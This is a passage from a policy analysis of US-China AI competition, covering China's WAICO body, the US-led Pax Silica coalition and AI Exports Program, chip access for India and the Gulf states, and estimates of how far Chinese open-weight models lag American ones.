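How far WAICO could make rules is unclear. Magliveras suggests that it might adopt binding principles without a new treaty, but he does not identify an article that obliges members to follow them. Most of its functions are to coordinate or encourage what governments already choose to do.

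### What China has actually promised

Most official statements about WAICO are too general to test. Nobody can easily show that China has failed to promote a "fair" or "people-centered" approach to AI. Xi was more specific in his speech on July 17, as Li (2026) reports in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*. He made three pledges with numbers or named partners:

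- China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs over five years.
- It will set up AI application centers with six groupings, among them the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).
- It will give 30 countries the use of MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

The training pledge is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each developing country in the Group of 77. A seminar place could mean a few days of lectures or a serious course. The weather system may do more good per dollar, since a country can benefit from better storm warnings without having its own AI engineers.

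China made these promises itself, and none of them depends on WAICO. The application centers are to be joint projects with other organizations, several of which include countries that have not signed the agreement. The clearest advantage of membership so far comes from China's draft export controls of October 2026, which would ease the terms for technology cooperation among WAICO members. If the final rules keep this provision, a government that wants restricted Chinese AI technology will have a practical reason to ratify the agreement.

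### Shifting an issue or creating a rival

In 2014, the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane introduced the idea of contested multilateralism, in which dissatisfied governments use one international institution to challenge another. They can move an issue to an existing body whose members or rules suit them better (regime shifting) or build a new body to compete with the old one (competitive regime creation).

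China has done both in AI. It prefers to discuss AI governance at the UN, where most developing countries take its side, and one of its standards committees took a method for testing robots to the International Telecommunication Union. Founding WAICO is a larger step. China had to persuade other governments to sign a treaty and will probably have to pay much of the cost, but it could shape the organization's purposes and bring it to Shanghai, which it could not do at the UN.

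In AI governance, WAICO fills a gap as much as it challenges existing rules. GPAI does not serve most of WAICO's signatories, and the UN has no AI treaty that WAICO could displace. Magliveras considers the UN's work on AI so thin that other organizations were bound to move in. Technical standards are different because the ISO and IEC already write them. WAICO would compete with those bodies if its members aligned their national standards with Chinese ones that departed from the international versions.

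Guey and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing WAICO with fourteen other AI governance arrangements. They finished in June 2026, before the signing, so they scored China's proposal rather than the signed agreement. Their scale runs from negative scores for an emphasis on rights and safety to positive scores for an emphasis on sovereignty and development. WAICO scores +2.0, and China's 2023 Initiative scores +1.5. They find that no established international body combines such a score with membership open to every state, and they conclude that WAICO would anchor a second center of AI governance.

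The gap that WAICO fills is narrower than that by their own figures. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is also open to every state and scores +1.0, half a point below the Initiative, which is the smallest step in the scoring. WAICO is still unusual as a permanent organization for AI alone, but the claim that its position was empty depends on where one sets the cutoff.

The paper also scored how much institutional structure each arrangement had, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO got one point out of five, the same as the 2023 Initiative and the BRICS statement on AI. The July agreement makes some provision for all five, but this does not mean that a secretariat and a budget are already in place.

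The signing lets us check three predictions by Guey and colleagues. They expected members to be mostly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, and they were right. They expected no political condition for entry, and Magliveras finds none. They also expected little overlap with GPAI. At least three of the 37 signatories belong to it, compared with the eight or nine we would expect if the two memberships were unrelated. These predictions were not very hard to make, and they concern who joins rather than what WAICO does.

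### A supplement, a sales channel or an empty shell

China presents WAICO as support for the UN and an answer to poorer countries' demand for a say. Guterres called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The complaint has substance, since Guey and colleagues scored eight Western or like-minded arrangements and found that none put development at the center. However, developing countries already have seats in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, so their exclusion from Western groups does not by itself explain why they need another organization.

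WAICO could also draw attention and loyalty away from the UN. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that China supports the UN selectively, favoring processes that governments control over ones where companies and civil society have a voice. He thinks WAICO could matter without replacing any existing forum, because officials who meet and train there may carry Chinese approaches into more influential forums.

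Cronin and Lai of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, see a commercial and strategic purpose in WAICO. In *How the US Can Counter China’s Emerging Tech Trap*, they expect China to use the organization, together with training, open models and infrastructure aid, to spread a complete set of Chinese technology, from chips and cloud services to standards. A government that builds its digital services on that technology would find it costly to switch, which could give Beijing leverage. They point to Indonesia, where Huawei dominates 5G networks and Alibaba and JD.com have invested in the largest online shopping platforms.

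The mechanism is plausible, and WAICO's role in matching buyers with suppliers fits it. But Chinese companies built their position in Indonesia before WAICO existed, which shows they can expand without it. China also cannot yet export the whole set in quantity because Huawei's chips are too scarce. Models are easier to export, but Beijing has little control over open-weight models once others have downloaded them. Lasting dependence is more likely in cloud services, telecommunications networks and government systems, which need ongoing support from the supplier.

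As a remedy, Cronin and Lai propose an American program that would offer partners chips, cloud services, standards and training. They say it would aim to make partners more independent. But it would bundle much the same things, so it could also be hard to leave.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, doubts that WAICO adds much so far. She sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries, and its vagueness reminds her of other recent Chinese initiatives. But she thinks it could give China steady support for its UN positions and help Chinese AI expand abroad. In her view, abrupt changes in American policy also make China look like the more predictable partner.

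The evidence from WAICO's first months fits Blablová's account best, because the specific pledges are China's own and the organization's leadership and budget are unsettled. That could change if members ratify quickly and the export advantage becomes law, in which case WAICO might become what Guey and colleagues describe as "less a rival rule-book than a caucus with an address."

WAICO would do little to relieve the Chinese AI sector's worst shortage, because no signatory makes high-bandwidth memory or the most advanced lithography machines for export. In November 2026, the United States added license requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, all founding signatories, and WAICO cannot offer them an equivalent supply. Chinese companies are more likely to gain customers, data about foreign needs, and wider acceptance of Chinese standards.

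### Conduct that would separate the readings

| What to watch | Supplement to the UN | Channel for Chinese technology | Body with little power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Many members pay a meaningful share | China and its companies pay for most projects | The budget stays small |
| Projects | Members choose among suppliers from several countries | Aid comes tied to Chinese cloud services or equipment | China keeps working mainly through bilateral deals |
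| Standards | Members adopt ISO and IEC texts | Members write distinct Chinese standards into law or purchasing rules | Guidelines appear and nobody applies them |
| Work at the UN | Members bring proposals that they shaped together | Members mainly defend Chinese suppliers and standards | Members take no common position |

The contracts will probably be more informative than the declarations. For example, engineers will be able to switch between models if their training covers several countries' models, but not if it covers only a single Chinese cloud platform. Safety work would also be informative. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate into giving unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. If WAICO published rigorous tests of Chinese models, including bad results, it would be doing something a sales channel has little reason to do.

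A count of Council votes may be less informative than it seems, because members will settle most questions by consensus and may drop proposals China dislikes before they reach a meeting. But the voting rules allow the other members to overrule China. If they did so on a matter China cares about, and China carried out the decision, that would be strong evidence for Beijing's description of the organization.

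## India and the Gulf states in US-led technology groups

India and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS alongside China, but neither has signed the WAICO agreement. Both have joined Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that the United States started in December 2025, and companies in both countries can buy Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. This makes them a useful comparison with China for testing why Washington excludes states. India should have trouble joining US-led groups if Washington shuts out states simply because they are growing, while both countries should have had to make concessions if it demands alignment.

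### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the founding Pax Silica declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven signatories at the launch, but it seems to include later arrivals, such as India. The European Union joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on wider access to AI.

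Signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* commits a government to very little. Members say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also intend to cooperate on investment security, unfair dumping and the protection of sensitive technology. The declaration guarantees no quantity of chips, sets no deadlines and does not name China. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

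The group also has no clear membership criteria. Cytera, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, wants Washington to define who qualifies and what partners must do. The Atlantic Council infers from the current membership that each country is there to fill a gap. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, India has engineers, and the Emirates and Qatar have energy and capital. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, declined to sign despite repeated American requests. A country that controls a real chokepoint was apparently in a position to refuse, though the EU's signature has since brought the Netherlands closer to the group.

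On November 15, 2026, ten members signed the more detailed San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common way to identify technologies and infrastructure that need protection, from manufacturing know-how to ports and data networks. They also called for each country to enforce its own rules more strongly and proposed five working groups. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle."

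There are few practical results so far. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. In August it offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, and gave applicants eight days to respond. The system would combine shipping and customs records to flag suspicious shipments, which might help catch smuggled chips. As of November 17, Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, could not confirm that the department had spent any of the fund or chosen anyone to build the system (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026).

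### What a buyer gets from the American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to spread American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from adversaries. Consortia of companies offer complete AI packages, which American diplomats present to foreign buyers as a list of options. The terms in the Federal Register (2025) required each consortium to name its target countries and explain who would build, own and operate the data centers.

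The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). It approved the first 33 packages in November, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. A second phase, for single deals that need not include a complete package, opened for applications on November 30.

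A package covers five layers: hardware and cloud services, data preparation, models, security, and applications. A buyer doesn't have to take all five. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the main conditions.

| Part of the package | Condition |
|---|---|
| Hardware | American content should make up at least 51 percent of the value, but the department can accept less |
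| Models | Americans must own at least 51 percent of the company behind the model, with some exceptions |
| Open-weight models | A qualifying American company can supply and support a foreign one, but not a Chinese one |
| Chinese companies | They cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners |
| Other foreign companies | They can join, but can lead on hardware or supply the models only in exceptional cases, and only for their home country |

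These conditions apply to the sellers. Buying a package does not commit a government to removing its Huawei equipment, but the package cannot include Alibaba's Qwen, and a Chinese company cannot install it.

Approved packages can get faster export reviews, referrals for federal loans and help from American officials. However, the International Trade Administration says approval guarantees neither an export license nor financing, so the US government can still block the chip exports.

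The Atlantic Council complained that foreign companies seemed unable to take part, which made the program less attractive to partners. The April 2026 call partly addresses this by admitting them, but the home-country rule still limits what they can gain. An Indian developer could supply the model in a package for India, but not in one for Kenya, where it might compete with an American model. Partners can therefore use the program to build up their home markets much more easily than to become exporters.

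### India joins late and keeps its other memberships

India had close technology ties with Washington well before Pax Silica. In January 2023 the two governments began the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology, which covered chips, AI and defense. The Trump administration continued the work in 2025 under a new name, TRUST. India also works with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, a security partnership.

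These ties did not secure equal access to chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers and put India, the Emirates and Singapore in the second. All three objected to the rule, which would have kept them behind the leaders. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before its main limits took effect.

India was absent when Pax Silica began in December 2025. The American ambassador said in January that India would be invited, and it signed in February, on the last day of the AI summit in New Delhi. India's engineering workforce and mineral plants can hardly have changed in those two months, but India and the United States had reached an interim trade deal after a long dispute over tariffs. The timing suggests that diplomacy determined when India joined, even if Washington wanted India for its size and skills.

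India joined an American coalition without having to leave other groups. It remained in BRICS, which it chaired in 2026, and the summit where it joined the coalition also produced a declaration that China, Russia and Iran endorsed. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. If India excludes Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, he expects it to do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecommunications equipment. He also advises Washington to promise not to arbitrarily withdraw technology that India has adopted.

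Such a promise would matter because India is becoming more dependent on American hardware even as it replaces foreign models with domestic ones. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion, funds Indian models and rents out computing power at subsidized prices. By late 2025 it had lined up about 38,000 processors, but Bhandari notes that this computing power comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Google's own processors.

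Indian companies might have preferred cheaper Chinese equipment. Bhandari argues that American export controls have made them less likely to buy it, because Chinese suppliers are short of chips and serve their home market first. Huawei has since begun to offer its newest chips to customers abroad, but in small quantities. The controls therefore also protect American suppliers from Chinese competition in India, whatever the Indian government decides.

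### Chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states had to accept more explicit conditions. Since October 2023, anyone selling them advanced AI chips has needed an American license. G42, the main AI company in the Emirates, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. Under American pressure, it began removing the equipment and sold its stakes in the Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported.

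The largest numbers in this table are for plans that date from President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Only one row is for chips that were already in place.

| Recipient | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Emirates as a whole | Up to 500,000 leading Nvidia chips a year | Preliminary agreement that Reuters reported in May 2025 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years | Company plan, May 2025 |
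| Microsoft in the Emirates | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s | Installed by November 2025 |
| Microsoft in the Emirates | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Licensed in September 2025 |
| G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | Approved in November 2025 |
| Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | Approved in November 2025 |

Far fewer chips were approved than planned. The planned 500,000 would have been about 8 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. G42 was to receive only a fifth of them, and the rest were to go to American companies in the Emirates. The approvals set maximum numbers, so they do not show how many chips arrived.

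The approvals are still large compared with what China can get. If 35,000 means single processors, each approval covers the equivalent of roughly 88,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's whole Horinger data center. It also exceeds the limit of about 50,000 that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for most second-tier countries through 2027.

The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. Humain has also reportedly promised not to buy from Huawei. These limits apply to the companies that receive the chips, not the whole country. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has run DeepSeek's models in its own data center.

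The United Arab Emirates has gone further into the American groups than Saudi Arabia. It signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Saudi Arabia did not, and it has a bilateral AI Acceleration Partnership with Washington. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, praised the partnership at a summit in June 2026, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Washington granted G42 and Humain equal chip approvals in November 2025, a month before Pax Silica began, so those approvals are not evidence of whether closer membership leads to a larger allowance.

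### Indonesia, Brazil and the case of Singapore

Indonesia and Brazil took a different course. Both are in BRICS and are founding signatories of WAICO, but they also rely heavily on American technology. In 2024, Microsoft announced investments of $1.7 billion in Indonesia and $2.7 billion in Brazil, mostly for cloud computing and AI.

In November 2026 the United States added license requirements for advanced chips going to both countries. The same rule covered Singapore, which had helped to found Pax Silica and had signed the San Francisco Declaration four days earlier, so the requirements were probably not a punishment for joining WAICO. India, a BRICS member, was not among the five countries added.

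The risk that Chinese companies would get the chips explains the list better. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that an Indonesian telecommunications company had bought servers with about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a Shanghai company to use. TikTok, which ByteDance founded, has announced a huge data center in Brazil. Megaspeed, the cloud company at the center of a large smuggling investigation, is based in Singapore. Singapore's membership in a US-led group did not outweigh this concern, although a license requirement is not a ban.

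### Swing states as brokers

According to a recent theory, countries positioned between the United States and China can turn that position into influence. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them technological swing states, meaning countries that have real technical ability and ties to both powers but cannot impose rules on everyone.

The argument for using a third country as an intermediary starts from the difficulty of understanding AI models. Even a developer with full access to a model often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, and companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to keep secrets. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and documented procedures. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims, so a third country with trusted institutions could certify systems, translate between sets of rules and help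 them agree.

Tran describes three strategies:

- South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it is an American ally. After the 2022 controls, it obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories.
- Singapore aligns selectively. It works with different partners on different tasks and offers AI governance rules that companies elsewhere can adopt.
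- India shapes the terms of debate. As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI toward development and inclusion.

The New Delhi summit, which took place after Tran wrote about India's plans for it, is the best evidence for the theory. India got the United States and China to endorse the same text a year after they had disagreed in Paris, partly by asking for very little. This was a kind of brokerage, but neither power had to trust an Indian audit or certificate.

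The other cases support Tran's theory less well. South Korea's waivers gave it time, but Washington withdrew them in 2025 and moved to yearly approvals. Tran presents South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule as part of its response to threats against the waivers in mid-2025, but Washington had already dropped that rule. The November 2026 license requirement weakens Tran's account of Singapore because it suggests that Washington preferred its own checks to Singapore's. However, Tran's theory is mainly about the governance of AI models, where trust in procedures may matter more than in chip sales.

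G42 fits the theory worst. It had ties to both the United States and China, and it gained access to American chips by giving up much of its connection to China. A company can make that exchange only once, and afterward it has less to offer as a go-between. The United Arab Emirates itself kept more freedom of action through BRICS and its trade with China.

Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start and does not claim that a central position automatically produces leverage. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, instead attributes leverage to what a country supplies. Liu considers complete self-reliance in AI unrealistic and therefore recommends small coalitions of countries with complementary strengths. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each specialize in part of the supply chain for the optical components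 in advanced AI chips.

Liu's approach explains the Netherlands' refusal to sign Pax Silica better than brokerage does, but it is less useful for explaining the Gulf. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are attractive partners because they have energy and capital, but other countries have both, so neither state could stop American companies from building AI.

### The terms offered to China

China can also buy some American chips, but on much worse terms.

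| Buyer | Newest Nvidia chips available | Limit on quantity | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian companies | Blackwell generation | The limits planned in 2025 never took effect | India is not among the countries that the November 2026 rule added |
| G42 and Humain | Blackwell generation | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents each in the 2025 approvals | Security and reporting rules, fewer ties with Huawei |
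| Companies in China | H200, from the generation before | Half of what Nvidia ships to American customers | Case-by-case licenses, American laboratory checks, screening of remote users |

The difference also applies to rented computing power. G42 was approved for more than a hundred times the computing power that a data center can provide to Chinese companies before its chip suppliers need a license. The exports program excludes all Chinese companies and models, and no promise about Huawei would make a Chinese company eligible.

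Membership in BRICS does not by itself keep a state out of these arrangements, since India and the United Arab Emirates are both members. Nor does an authoritarian government, which the Emirates and Saudi Arabia both have. Growth alone did not keep India out either, but India is not yet a rival. Its economy is about a fifth the size of China's, and neither India nor the Gulf states make leading AI chips or models that compete with the best American ones. They are customers and investors, so American companies gain from letting them in.

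The comparison therefore cannot show whether the United States excludes China because of its power, its alignment or both. It also offers little support for the claim that newcomers gain influence after joining. India and the Emirates can help run the working groups, but Washington still decides on the licenses and can change the terms without asking them. The comparison lacks an ally that is also a technological rival. Japan in the 1980s came closer to that case, and the United States limited how it sold its chips. A stronger test would be an Indian company taking foreign customers from Nvidia or OpenAI while India remained in Pax Silica.

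## Competing predictions for China's AI sector

Indian and Emirati companies can buy chips that Washington withholds from Chinese ones. That could leave China's AI sector further behind, or it could push China to build a chip supply that nobody else can cut off. Forecasters disagree about which is more likely, largely because they make different assumptions about computing power, time and what Beijing would do anyway.

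### Compute decides

On the first prediction, China remains dependent on foreign chips and the gap in AI widens. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, makes the case in five steps:

1. The best models need the most compute, both for training and for the experiments that lead to better methods.
2. China cannot make enough good chips, and its shortfall is growing.
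3. Chinese developers have talented staff, but they have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models.
4. The United States and its allies can close those routes.
5. American models could then be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028.

Others share the premise about compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors and that a leading system might need millions by 2030. David Feith of the Hudson Institute calls compute "China's principal chokepoint", but warns that the American advantage will last only if policy preserves it.

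The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that talented researchers might not make up for a shortage of chips, because they need compute to test their ideas. In the group's model, having 1,000 times as many excellent researchers makes progress only 25 times faster, so having two to four times as much talent would help China very little.

The third step of Anthropic's argument is the weakest. Chinese developers used all three routes, but nobody has measured how far behind they would be otherwise. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

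### Controls that speed up self-reliance

The second prediction is that the controls will create the rival they are meant to hold back. As long as Chinese companies can buy better foreign chips, they have little reason to use domestic ones. A ban sends their money and engineering time to Huawei and its suppliers, and China eventually develops a chip industry beyond American control.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies think tighter controls would hasten Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* goes further, saying that Chinese companies are already making AI progress less dependent on the amount of hardware they have.

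Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls, under programs such as Made in China 2025. This is a good reply to the claim that the controls caused China's ambition, but a weaker one to the claim that they gave Chinese chipmakers customers.

The effect of the controls also depends on what they cover. A ban on finished chips creates demand for Chinese substitutes, while a ban on chipmaking equipment makes those substitutes harder to produce. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, but only in the late 2030s if the United States strictly controls equipment and components too.

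Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. If AI takes at least ten years to have its main effect on national power, a short American lead matters less and a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry matters more. The AI Futures Project partly agrees. It thinks China will be in a strong position if AI does not begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s. The first two predictions could therefore both come true, one after the other.

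### Two separate systems

A third prediction is that China and the United States will end up with separate technology systems, each with its own chips, software, models and customers. For that to happen, China's push for self-reliance would have to succeed at nearly every layer, and other countries would have to choose a side. The Cipher Brief argues that this separation has begun, describing a parallel Chinese ecosystem "totally independent of Western influence."

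In *Decoupling Risks*, a study for the Washington think tank ITIF, Long (2025) treats separation as a possible result of American policy. To estimate the costs, Long models a hypothetical case in which controls at first deprive American chip companies of a tenth of their Chinese revenue, then gradually spread to every kind of chip. Long does not present this as the likely outcome.

China's AI sector is not "totally independent" in 2026. Most Chinese AI developers use American programming frameworks, and many of Huawei's chips contain South Korean memory. Ding points out that Perplexity, an American AI company, has also offered its subscribers a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and calls the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese system "fanciful at best."

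### Dependence that differs by layer

The fourth prediction is that each side will keep needing the other, but for different things. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, supports this prediction with an index of market size, supply share and technical ability at eight layers. It compares China with a "G7+" bloc made up of the G7, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

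| Layer | Who is ahead |
|---|---|
| Critical raw materials, including magnets and batteries | China, dominant |
| Energy | China |
| Semiconductors | G7+, dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+, dominant |
| AI models | Parity |
| Connectivity, such as mobile networks and undersea cables | G7+, slightly |
| Connected devices | China, dominant |
| Applications and digital services | G7+, dominant |

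Goujon and colleagues think Washington pays too much attention to chips, cloud services and models, where America is strong. They expect China to do well as AI moves into robots, vehicles and factories, if foreign markets stay open to it. However, their index pools countries that often disagree into one score for the bloc, which overstates what the United States could do alone. It also counts raw materials and devices as AI layers, which favors China.

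Ding also doubts that China is especially good at putting technology to use. China has large cloud companies, but by his account its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI spreads the same way, China could make most of the world's robots and still be slow to use AI in its own offices.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are roughly three months behind the best American models on general tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared.

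The estimate depends on which date is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, so customers could use it 52 days after Fable 5.1. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 368.

The lag is longer on some other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on those with private questions.

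| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | A general index | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A different general index, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
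| The same | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that headline scores overstate open models' abilities, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. But the comparison rests on only about 110 data points. The trend in open models' lag is also uncertain. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag shrank from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months, while Epoch AI found a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

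All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. Anthropic says these companies increasingly keep their best models closed, so the lag between open and closed models is an imperfect measure of the lag between China and the United States.

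### A small gap in models, a large gap in compute

A gap of three or four months looks strange beside the difference in computing power. Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about seven times China's share. Part of the explanation is that methods improve. A developer with fewer chips can reach the same score later, when it takes less computing to get there. If its compute stays constant, then roughly:

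lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly improvement in efficiency)

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given score falls to a third each year. A developer with one fifth of the leader's compute would then be about 18 months behind, while one with half to two thirds would be four to eight months behind. The lag would be shorter if the follower kept adding chips.

The relevant compute ratio is between single projects, not countries. The AI Futures Project used this point to explain why it expected China to lag by only three to six months even though America had five times the compute. Google, the American company with the most advanced compute, had about 15 percent of the world total and used much of it for other work. The group expected China to pool two thirds of its chips in one national project with about 10 percent of the world total, compared with 15 to 20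 percent for the American leader.

China has not visibly done this. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others still train their own models, and the AI Futures Project put DeepSeek's share of world compute at barely 1 percent. Something else must be keeping the gap small. The group mentions that research ideas leak quickly between companies through published papers, staff who change jobs and the models' answers. Distillation, foreign chips and Chinese developers' own advances in efficiency also help.

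The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the theory that Chinese progress is all distillation, because the model improved after American companies had strengthened their defenses against it. The improvement is evidence against the extreme version of that theory. But Moonshot could have collected outputs from American models before the defenses were strengthened, so Kimi K3.1 Pro does not show how well Moonshot would do without those outputs.

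A benchmark result also requires only one finished model, while a business has to serve millions of requests and prepare the next model at the same time, so the shortage of compute is more visible in business. According to 佘, Chinese companies released only faster, cheaper models from late July 2026 until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, while American companies released several flagships.

The gap in revenue is much wider than the gap in test results. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. On average, each of the six earns about one thirtieth as much as each of the two American companies. Lower prices explain only some of this, since Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects suggests that the gap also exists because customers pay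 most for tasks that only the newest closed models can do, and that by the time an open model can do them, there are more valuable tasks to pay for.

Low revenue makes it harder to buy chips, which in turn makes it harder to earn revenue. The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that export controls made each unit of compute about 60 percent more expensive for them. American companies would therefore have had far more compute even without the controls.

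### Which country a chip shock would hurt more

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions. Its model covers a shock to supplies from Taiwan and a decoupling. It traces chips through the economy using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

This matters because companies that buy no chips can still depend on them. Suppose a maker of washing machines spends 10 percent of its revenue on control boards, and the board maker spends 30 percent of its revenue on chips. The washing machines then depend on chips worth 3 percent of their maker's revenue, though its own accounts show none. If *A* is the table of direct purchases per dollar of output, economists add up every step of the chain:

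total requirements = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

The first term covers direct suppliers, the second covers their suppliers, and so on. China probably comes out as more exposed because it assembles so much of the world's electronics. A missing chip can stop manufacturers there from finishing a phone, a car or factory equipment.

Input-output tables describe trade in a normal year and usually assume that industries cannot change their mix of inputs, so they largely leave out stockpiles and new suppliers. They also measure an input by its price, although a cheap part can be as hard to replace as an expensive one. The figure of 2.7 compares two whole economies, so it is weak evidence of which country's AI companies would lose more.

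TSMC makes American AI companies' best chips in Taiwan, and CFR's *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that fighting around the island would put their whole industry at risk. A country with less overall exposure could still have a very exposed AI sector.

### What America needs from China

*Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) applies the same kind of analysis to the United States. Using global input-output data, it shows that American industry relies on China far more than its direct imports suggest, because Chinese parts arrive inside goods from other countries. It also finds that exposure was fairly modest for the economy as a whole.

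Modest totals can mislead in chipmaking. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that a little over 5 percent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China. But China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. A factory that cannot get an essential material may have to stop production, even if that material is a small part of its budget.

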